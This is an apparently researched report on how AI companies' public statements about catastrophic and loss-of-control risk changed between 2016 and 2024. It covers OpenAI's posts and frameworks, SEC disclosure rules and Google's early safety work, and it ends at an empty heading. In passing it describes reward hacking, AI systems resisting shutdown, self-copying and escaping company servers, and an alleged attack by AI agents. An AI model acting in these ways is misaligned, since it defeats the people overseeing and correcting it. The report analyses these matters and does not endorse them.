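# How AI companies' public statements about risk changed, 2016 to 2024

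## The documents, the vocabulary and the competing explanations

Between 2016 and 2024, several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) began to say publicly that the technology might escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Others avoided such language, and some used it with one audience but not another. The companies are OpenAI, the San Francisco firm that makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021; Google, with its London laboratory DeepMind; and Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Most are or have been frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. OpenAI and DeepMind were founded to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

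Manufacturers do not usually say that their products might kill many people, so observers have tried to explain why AI companies' language changed, and their explanations conflict. Testing these explanations requires checking which dangers a company means by "risk" and "safety", because companies have used both words for very different ones. It also requires checking where a statement appears, because the same sentence has different legal consequences on a website and in a filing to investors.

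### Four kinds of harm

A risk narrative is a company's public account of what could go wrong with AI, who would cause it and what should be done. Two companies can agree on what could go wrong and differ on the rest. For example, both may write that a model could help someone build a weapon, while one asks for a licensing law and the other promises better filters. The sample sentences below are invented to show how a company might phrase each kind of harm.

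Bias and privacy harms can come from ordinary AI systems, as when a hiring tool marks down women or a chatbot repeats someone's home address, so people can worry about them without believing in AGI. A company might write, "Our models can reflect unfair patterns in their training data and may reveal personal information."

Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with an AI system. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, similarly describes it as intentionally using AI to cause harm or for criminal purposes. A company might write, "Criminals could use our models to break into computer networks or to plan an attack with a biological weapon." In that sentence, people outside the company do the harm, and the company appears to be trying to stop them.

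Loss of control is a risk that comes from the product itself. The term means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways that people can no longer correct or stop. A company might say, "A future system could pursue goals we did not intend and resist our attempts to shut it down." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places loss of control under malfunctions.

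Existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of a comparably permanent disaster. The sentence "If we build machines more capable than ourselves before we know how to control them, humanity may not survive" describes such a risk. Loss of control could lead to a disaster of this kind, but a claim that control may be lost is separate from a claim that humanity may not survive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that even cases where nobody can regain control would vary in severity, and that not all of them would end in extinction or catastrophe.

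Catastrophic risk, a chance of harm on a very large scale such as mass deaths, cuts across these kinds, since either misuse or loss of control could produce it. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers enacted in September 2025, sets a numerical threshold. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, that threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A factory explosion can cause that much harm, so a company can warn of "catastrophic risk" in the California sense without saying anything about human extinction.

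"Loss of control" is defined even less precisely. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries. The 2026 safety report uses the term only for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses it for people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That definition could include one laboratory's trouble with one system.

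A third usage is weaker than either. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited human direction) during testing (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The case centres on an intrusion in July 2026, when about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. The attack was serious, but it ended, and it probably falls short of the 2026 report's definition.

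### Three kinds of document

Website posts have the widest audience, including customers, journalists, possible recruits, other researchers and politicians. The company chooses the subject and timing, and may use a post to announce a product, publish research or set out principles. Vocabulary varies with the audience even within one company. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched OpenAI's output from December 2015 to July 2025 for any form of the word "ethics". They found it in 3.8% of 424 website articles and 17.2% of 180 research publications, and suggest that academic readers expect at least some mention of ethics.

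For most of the period, the penalty for a false post came from general consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive marketing, including marketing about AI. GZERO Media's *FTC cracks down on deceptive claims with AI* describes the FTC's case against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" that could not do what the company promised and settled for $193,000. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes another case, against a company called Workado, over performance claims for a tool that detects AI-written text. Officials can test claims like these, about what a product could do when it was sold, but they can test almost nothing in a statement such as "Advanced AI may one day escape human control."

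Claims about a company's own precautions are easier to check. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public", and part of the complaint concerns what the company told the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80-odd incidents. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution, and any profits from the alleged violations. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

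SB 53 more directly forbids a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law dates from 2025, so it did not apply to what companies wrote about catastrophe between 2016 and 2024.

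Filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, have a narrower audience, mainly investors and their lawyers. The two relevant forms are the 10-K, the annual report that companies listed in the United States must file, and the S-1, the registration document a company files before first selling shares to the public. According to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a company may not lawfully offer shares without registration or an exemption. The main part of an S-1 is the prospectus, which the SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024) calls the "selling" document, though it must also describe the risks of buying. Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia filed 10-Ks throughout these years. OpenAI and Anthropic filed none because they were privately held, so their absence from the filings is not evidence about their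 candour.

False or incomplete statements in a 10-K carry heavier penalties. A company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that the filing is accurate, and the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* explains that the law prohibits making materially false statements or omitting material facts needed to keep the rest from being misleading. The SEC does not vouch for the contents. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) lists SEC enforcement, private lawsuits and even criminal charges as possible consequences of a false or incomplete filing. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC brought 583 enforcement actions on all subjects, with $8.2 billion in financial remedies.

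Companies put their warnings to investors in a section called risk factors, which lists what could harm the company or its investors. The SEC's rule asks for the "material factors" that make an investment speculative or risky. To show how far lawyers have stretched the phrase, the law firm Cooley (2025) compares Microsoft's 1986 registration statement, which had a page and a half of risk factors, with Meta's from 2012, which had 22 pages. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins (2026), recalled supporting the 2005 rule that extended risk factors from prospectuses to annual reports. He had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night", but said the result was disclosure "written by lawyers for lawyers".

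That section depends on the meaning of "material". A fact is material if it is important enough that a reasonable investor would want to know it. Under the Supreme Court's version, which the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) quotes, the fact must be one that would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. Accountants had come to treat errors under 5% as harmless, but the SEC's staff told them that a percentage could only be a first step in deciding what was material, since a small error might, for instance, turn a loss into a profit or conceal an unlawful transaction.

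The test is based on what matters to investors, which limits what a filing can reveal about a company's view of AI. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, companies need only disclose risks that are material to their business or investors, so wider harms to society may go unmentioned. Companies include a danger to the public when it could lead to a lawsuit, a new regulation or the loss of customers. Human extinction would also ruin shareholders, but a bulletin about errors in company accounts gives little help in assessing a risk that is so uncertain and extreme.

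A warning can also protect the company that gives it, because the company can later argue that its shareholders knew of the danger. Atkins asked whether risk factors exist to inform investors or to build a defence against lawsuits. The legal protection gives companies a reason to list many risks in general terms, but fear of liability may also discourage them from admitting specific technical weaknesses, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. The share of companies mentioning AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, but that rise alone cannot show how many of them had become worried.

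A policy submission is a written answer to a government consultation, or a letter or testimony to lawmakers. Its readers are officials and legislators, and its purpose is to influence a rule. Under the federal false-statements law, *18 U.S. Code § 1001*, anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter before the US government can face up to five years in prison. The law doesn't cover honest mistakes, and because it applies only to federal matters, it doesn't cover a letter to California's legislature. As PolicyRisk explains, for Congress it covers only administrative matters and the investigations or reviews of committees, so a letter urging senators to reject a bill seems to fall outside it. Much of a typical submission is also opinion about what the law should be, which is hard to prove false.

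Emails and messages between company leaders are a useful check on all three, because the leaders mostly did not expect the public to read them. Lawsuits have since made some of these messages public.

### The advances behind the statements

Accounts of why people in the industry changed their tone cite the same five events. The last four concern language models, which learn to produce text by predicting it.

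- March 2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one.
- February 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote plausible paragraphs on demand.
- May 2020: OpenAI described GPT-3, a model over a hundred times larger that could attempt many new tasks from a few examples.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which put a language model in a free chat window for anyone to use.
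- March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, which passed a simulated bar exam for lawyers.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

Regulatory capture is regulation shaped to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. According to this explanation, the leading developers warn of disaster to obtain rules, such as licences, that they can afford but smaller rivals cannot.

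Another suspicion is that talk of enormous danger helps companies recruit researchers, raise money and attract press coverage, because it implies enormous power. Wilfley and colleagues make a related point about OpenAI. In their reading, the language of safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) helped the company win support from technical teams, investors and partners.

Legal and investor pressure may also lead a company to add warnings, or to soften them, whatever its leaders think. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues review earlier research that found companies often played down climate and cybersecurity risks in their filings until regulators forced them to report more.

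Sincere updating is the explanation that companies changed their statements because their leaders' beliefs had changed. Someone who saw GPT-3 or GPT-4 do things they had thought were decades away might well start to talk differently.

| Explanation | Timing of warnings | Differences between firms | Private statements | Conduct when a binding law is proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | Rise as lawmakers start drafting rules | Loudest from the largest developers | Discuss rules as an advantage over rivals | Support rules that weigh most on smaller rivals |
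| Recruitment, fundraising and publicity | Cluster around launches, hiring and funding rounds | Loudest from young firms that need staff and money | Discuss image and attention; show less alarm than public statements | Welcome regulation in general; resist costly specifics |
| Legal and investor pressure | Follow lawsuits, disclosure rules and share sales | Listed firms resemble one another and differ from private ones | Differ from public wording, which follows legal advice | Take the side that lowers cost and liability |
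| Sincere updating | Follow advances in AI, perhaps after a delay | Track leaders' beliefs more than size or legal status | Match public statements, or voice the worry earlier | Accept some binding rules at a cost to themselves |

More than one row can be true at once. A chief executive can fully believe a warning and also notice that it helps with hiring. Timing alone will rarely distinguish between the explanations. The statement on extinction risk that leading AI executives signed in May 2023 fits the timing column in at least three rows, because GPT-4 had just appeared, legislators in Washington and Brussels were discussing rules for AI, and developers were raising large sums. Private messages and how companies respond to a bill with real penalties should separate the explanations better, although the evidence on both is less complete.

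## OpenAI's website and its chief executive's statements, 2015 to 2024

In February 2015, before he ran an AI company, Sam Altman published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his personal blog. He was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. He wrote that the development of superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen, but less likely to kill everyone.

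Altman argued that a machine could threaten people without being malicious. Programs work towards a "fitness function", a measure of success, and he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory that they often do so in ways nobody predicted. A machine far more capable than people, pursuing almost any goal, might need the resources that people live on, or people might be in its way. Altman compared this to people killing bacteria when they wash their hands, without any ill will. He wrote that surviving such a machine "may not be possible". He expected the machine to be a long way off, but called dismissing the danger for that reason "sloppy, dangerous thinking".

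This is an existential risk from loss of control, and misuse plays almost no part in it. Altman also wanted governments to act. The second part of the post, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, opens under the heading "The need for regulation". OpenAI was founded ten months after the post, which makes it harder to argue that Altman began warning about extinction to sell a product or to burden rivals. The post doesn't establish what he hoped to gain, and the founders' private emails are better evidence of that.

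OpenAI's founding announcement that December, *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), was much milder. Altman and Elon Musk co-chaired the new non-profit, and the announcement's named authors were two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that human-level AI "could damage society if built or used incorrectly". This wording suggests both faults in the system itself and misuse, but they explained neither and did not mention extinction. Their remedy was a laboratory without shareholders that would publish its research and share any patents.

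The word "safely" has since disappeared from that announcement on OpenAI's website. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), published the same day as the announcement, reproduced the original text, which said OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording from the website a day later. In 2026, the sentence on the website ended "as possible", under the original date and with no note of a change. Someone may have been tidying a clumsy phrase, but the company's current website is not a reliable record of what it once said.

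Altman defended the plan to spread AI widely by telling an interviewer that "many, many AIs" would work to stop "the occasional bad actors", whereas nothing would counteract a single dominant AI if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. An essay on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, objected that people on both sides kept discussing who would "use" a vastly superhuman intelligence, "as if it were a microwave or something". Altman had made much the same point in a February post, which described a machine with no user in charge of it.

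OpenAI's next statement of principles was its Charter of April 2018, which defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The danger it described most specifically was "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI also promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", which covers misuse, but it did not say what would happen if the safety precautions failed.

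Brockman was more specific on his own blog. In an undated post, *The OpenAI Mission*, he listed the risks of AGI "pursuing goals misspecified by its operator", of malicious people subverting an AGI already in use, and of an economy that grows without improving human lives. Only the misspecified goals resemble Altman's 2015 scenario.

The promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing looks like evidence of sincerity because it could have required the company to give up a great deal, though OpenAI kept for itself the judgement of which rivals were safety-conscious and left the details to "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI also warned about a race, but wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence, which was a reason to join one. In April 2026 the company published new principles that mention AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the Charter, and index.vn describes their position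 on competition as a complete reversal.

### Withholding GPT-2

In the Charter, OpenAI also predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. It cited that prediction ten months later, when it announced a new language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, releasing only a much smaller version. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), described a full model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), trained on text from 8 million web pages.

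OpenAI said it made this decision because people might misuse such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. None of these harms involves a model escaping anyone's control. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking attention. Packt Hub collected some of their tweets from that week. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing the results. Mark Riedl called the decision to withhold the model a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, which had good work to show, could make it look more dangerous by withholding it, and could then "talk about saving the world". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, took no position on withholding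 the model but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

Howard (2019), a researcher who had helped develop the underlying methods, thought academics were wrong to dismiss the model for lacking a new algorithm, since every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by it. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, he estimated that copying it would take about 80 specialised chips for a month, or roughly $50,000 of rented computing, and perhaps twice that with trial and error. Withholding the model might therefore allow a couple of months for discussion. It would also keep the model from small organisations, but not from a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign, which Howard considered the most likely source of serious abuse, and it would leave defenders with less to work with. He did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

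In February, OpenAI had given no schedule for releasing larger versions and had said only that it would discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called "staged release", which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's earlier position. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the intervals gave time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

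Research from those months supported some of the original concern. In August OpenAI reported a study by its partners at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute later showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies. But OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. When it released the full model, OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

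That result doesn't show whether the caution was useful or unnecessary, because few people had access to the full model while OpenAI was looking for abuse. It also doesn't rule out a publicity motive. The February announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs, and the company had shown a demonstration version to selected news outlets. But nine months of studies with outside universities would be a lot of work just for publicity, and the danger OpenAI described was modest compared with Altman's 2015 warning.

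In 2025, OpenAI gave a different account of the episode in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It said it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single sudden step, so it made sense to rehearse by treating existing systems "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had done with GPT-2. The company now expected gradual progress, and had concluded that releasing systems and learning from their use "aids rather than opposes safety".

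Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes him as answering "None of it" to the claim that a belief in sudden AGI had motivated the decision. Brundage argued that the incremental release was an early case of the approach OpenAI now favoured. He also feared that the new account made concern look alarmist without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

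The 2019 announcement mostly supports him. Every malicious use OpenAI listed was plausible with GPT-2 or a slightly better model, and none required a sudden leap to AGI. OpenAI's version also has some basis, because the announcement cited the Charter and presented the decision partly as practice for harder ones. But the company gave specific reasons in 2019, and its 2025 account mentioned them only in passing, as "malicious applications".

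### The return of extinction in 2023

In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that AGI would bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". He acknowledged that some people in the field considered the dangers fictitious, but wrote that "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". He also warned that a "misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world", as could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead.

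"Planning for AGI and beyond," Altman's 2023 post, covers the same kinds of harm as his earlier writing, but in more guarded language. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he promised that OpenAI would operate "as if these risks are existential," without saying how likely he thought extinction was. He argued that releasing a series of gradually stronger systems was the best way to prepare society for AGI, though he allowed that OpenAI might change course if the dangers of release grew. This approach also suited a company with a popular new product. He supported independent audits before new releases and said that AI developers might at some point need to agree to slow down.

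OpenAI used its strongest language about risk in mid-2023. In May, Altman signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk and, with Brockman and Sutskever, published "Governance of superintelligence", a proposal addressed mainly to governments. In July, the company announced a new research team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". They believed it could arrive within the decade and that nobody had a way of "preventing it from going rogue".

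Developers made models behave by having people judge the models' answers and training the models towards the answers people preferred. The team argued that people would be unable to judge reliably the work of systems much more intelligent than themselves, so this method would fail for the systems where it mattered most. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability to help align more capable systems, and hoped to solve the core technical problem in four years.

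This announcement is the plainest warning on OpenAI's website in these years that loss of control could lead to extinction. OpenAI also used it to recruit machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment ("this is your time to make the switch!") and linked to open positions. That fits the recruitment explanation, although anyone who believed the warning would also have wanted to hire. OpenAI made the announcement testable by dedicating a stated share of its computing power, "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to the problem over four years.

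### The end of the Superalignment team

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned a few days later, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The company then disbanded the team, which had lasted ten months, and moved its roughly 25 members to other groups.

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to that share. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its regular quarterly allocation was far smaller, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more. Five of them thought the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, dismissed Altman and then had to take him back. One source said the shortage had existed from the start.

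Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, so only the sources' side is available. They had a reason to stay anonymous, because departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this provision, and that he had not known about it and was embarrassed by it.

The pledge was also loosely worded. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%, or whether most of it could come in the fourth year. OpenAI had promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, to which it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have counted other teams' work towards the 20%. But Leike, who led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The announcement had given the possible end of humanity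 as the reason for setting up the team, which OpenAI closed within a year.

Altman and Brockman replied that the company's safety efforts had to grow along with "the stakes of each new model". They put more weight on testing the models under development and less on theories about how to control future ones. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports the company's explanation that it was integrating long-term safety work more deeply into its research teams. Google and Meta had also dispersed safety staff and defended the decision in similar terms, while critics argued that a separate team is better placed to secure resources. Before the end of the month, OpenAI had announced a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman among its leaders, to make recommendations on all the company's projects (Fortune, 2024).

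### Catastrophe as a set of tests

The preference for testing had already led OpenAI to publish a long document, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. It defines catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. The definition "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk". Its financial threshold is hundreds of times higher than the one California later wrote into SB 53. In the framework's 2025 revision, OpenAI replaced "many" people with "thousands".

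The company would grade each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. Three mainly concern harm people might do with a model: cyberattacks, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fourth, "model autonomy", covers what a model can do by itself. OpenAI presented it partly as another misuse risk, since an autonomous model could help someone run large operations that resist being shut down, but the upper grades describe loss of control.

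A model graded low takes single steps when told to. One graded medium can chain many actions together and acquire resources, for example by renting a server. One graded high can carry out open-ended research that would be a real step towards improving itself. One graded critical can survive and copy itself "in the wild" with little human instruction, escape from the company's computers, or conduct AI research entirely alone. OpenAI wrote that "controlling the model would be very difficult" at that point, and that the model might set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle of self-improvement.

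The framework allowed OpenAI to release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and to continue developing it only if it scored high or below. So by the end of 2023, the company had restated Altman's old fear as something its staff could measure. This is more useful than a general warning because outsiders can later compare the grades with the company's decisions. The tone also changed. OpenAI had warned in the Superalignment announcement that humanity might die out, whereas the framework made loss of control the top grade on one of four scales, and most models would score well below it.

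### "The Intelligence Age"

Altman's writing became more optimistic. In September 2024 he published an essay, "The Intelligence Age", on a personal site. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away* (Morris, 2024) highlighted its boldest prediction, that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days (!)". Three thousand days is a little over eight years. Altman expected disruption to jobs and wrote that the future would "not be an entirely positive story". He argued that the benefits were large enough to justify finding a way through the risks. He did not mention extinction. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, called the essay a sales pitch.

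In 2015 Altman said that superhuman machines might be ten or a hundred years away and that people should fear them. In 2024 he thought they might be less than ten years away, but he sounded much less afraid. If his change in tone reflected his beliefs, he must have become considerably more confident that people could control such machines. Fourteen months earlier, however, OpenAI had announced that nobody knew how to control them.

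OpenAI also needed a lot of money. In late 2024 it announced $6.6 billion of new investment, which would turn into debt unless the company became a more conventional business whose investors could own shares without a cap on profits (Fortune, 2026). Altman had presented that cap in "Planning for AGI and beyond" as a safeguard, meant to remove any incentive to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". In the Fortune article, Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, reads a later change to OpenAI's mission statement as a sign that the company had chosen profit over safety. The funding terms seem stronger evidence of this than the wording, because they changed what the owners stood to gain from a risky release.

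In a later post about superintelligence, Altman still named alignment as one of two crucial safety challenges, according to TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*. The other was keeping superintelligence out of the hands of a few. But Altman's *Abundant Intelligence* (2025) was mainly about building more data centres, and in it he suggested that access to AI might eventually be "a fundamental human right".

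OpenAI's website also became less stark, though it continued to describe severe risks. In July 2023 the company wrote that its current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". By 2025 it believed that more intelligent models could help to align superintelligence, though it conceded that this was "not yet proven". Its 2025 page on safety and alignment still said that AI might "undermine human control" and that possible outcomes were as bad as "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, complained that the page overlooked considerations about alignment that OpenAI had previously explicitly acknowledged.

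### Counting the word "safety"

A few prominent texts may not represent everything a company publishes. In the same study that found so little mention of ethics, Wilfley and colleagues examined a broader set, the 424 articles from the website's news and research sections. They grouped related words under 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" all count as "safe", and totalled the mentions of each concept for each year. They also read and coded a smaller set of articles by hand. The table gives their word-count totals for four of the concepts.

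| Concept | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0 | 13 | 16 | 30 | 121 | 27 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| risk | 0 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| alignment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| ethics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Mentions of safety rose more than tenfold between 2022 and 2024, and mentions of risk more than eightfold. Wilfley and colleagues did not adjust these totals for the number or length of the articles. OpenAI had far more products to write about in 2024 than in 2020, and a company that publishes more will use most words more often, so some of the increase would have happened even if its concerns had stayed the same.

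Word counts also combine different meanings of the same word. "Policy" appears 143 times in 2017, well before OpenAI said much about government, because in one branch of machine learning a "policy" is the rule a program uses to choose its actions. The jump in "safe" in 2019 came at least partly from OpenAI's release that year of Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for training software agents to avoid hazards, because each use of the name added to the total. The counts also give equal weight to a sentence about blocking obscene images and a sentence about a model escaping human control.

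The collection may also include pages that OpenAI edited after publishing them. The original founding announcement contained the word "safely", but the study records no mention of safety in 2015, which suggests that the researchers collected an edited version. They describe their material as a snapshot of what OpenAI chose to publish, and note that the company has also changed the labels on old articles. One missing word is negligible in a rise of several hundred mentions, but nobody knows how many other pages have changed.

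These limits help to explain how "safety" could appear more often while Altman's talk of extinction softened. After ChatGPT, OpenAI had reasons to write about safety that didn't involve human extinction. It had a mass-market product and had to explain to parents, business customers and regulators how it dealt with harmful content, privacy and fraud. In 2024, for example, it published a commitment on child safety. It also issued reports on the testing of new models, so more launches meant more paragraphs about safety.

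Safety had also become part of the company's organisation. Wilfley and colleagues found that in 2023 and 2024 the word "safety" increasingly appeared in phrases such as "safety security committee". OpenAI created that committee just after it disbanded the Superalignment team, so losing its main group working on extinction may have increased its use of the word. The number of news articles that OpenAI labelled "Safety" fell from 13 in 2023 to 10 in 2024, while total mentions of the word rose by 79%. Much of the growth therefore probably came from longer articles, or from articles mainly about something else.

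OpenAI says it changed its approach because it stopped expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. If progress is gradual, a company can use each model to anticipate problems with the next, and can reasonably write more about testing and less about catastrophe. But that belief cannot by itself explain the softer language. Altman was already arguing for a gradual transition in February 2023, when he promised to treat the risks as existential, and OpenAI published its starkest warning of extinction five months later.

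## Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia in public

Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia were large, profitable businesses before AI became central to them, and none was founded to build AGI. None of their chief executives published anything like Altman's 2015 post. But Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, and DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI, so two accounts of risk developed inside Google.

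### Google and the cleaning robot

In June 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to treat AI safety as an ordinary engineering problem. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when people give a machine-learning system the wrong objective, train it carelessly or make other mistakes in building it. They wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking the "extreme scenarios" of superintelligent machines with badly specified goals that public discussion had dwelt on.

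"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used an office-cleaning robot as its main example. If the robot's designers reward it for seeing no mess, it can earn the reward by switching off its vision instead of cleaning, which the paper called "reward hacking". If they reward it only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in the way, because its objective doesn't include the vase. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they could not list everything else a robot might damage. The other three problems were how to supervise a system when people can't check its work often, how to let it experiment without trying something disastrous (such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet), and how to keep it reliable in places unlike those where it was trained.

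"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster. A year earlier, Sam Altman had written that a machine could wipe out humanity in the same way, as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Amodei and colleagues expected such problems to matter more as systems grew more capable. They also wrote that a machine in direct control of an industrial process might cause harm that people could not correct or oversee, which is close to a definition of loss of control.

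Google's announcement of the paper was milder still. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and described the five problems as "minor issues today". MIT Technology Review suggested Google was looking for a "middle way" on AI danger, when some experts believed speculation about superintelligence was harming the field. Yet barely two weeks earlier, DeepMind had announced work with Oxford researchers on a "kill switch" for rogue AI, according to eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems*.

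Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who worked at Google at the time, later co-founded Anthropic and signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so they probably didn't think the larger danger was absurd. They more likely chose modest examples because they wanted other machine-learning researchers to work on the problems, and many of those researchers disliked talk of superintelligence. The examples gave Google a way to discuss safety without alarming anyone.

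In the *Founders' Letter* that opened Alphabet's annual report for 2017, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin listed Olah's post first among the company's notable work on AI safety (Brin, 2017). He wrote that safety concerns ranged from "the fears of sci-fi style sentience" to testing self-driving cars. The phrase about sentience describes the long-term worry badly, since neither the robot that breaks the vase nor Altman's machine has to be conscious.

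In June 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse military drone footage, Google published its AI Principles. They listed seven objectives and four kinds of application that the company would not pursue, including weapons. They did not mention loss of control, superintelligence or extinction. Google promised to avoid "unintended results that create risks of harm" and to keep its AI "subject to appropriate human direction and control", but did not discuss how that control might fail.

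### Two voices inside one company

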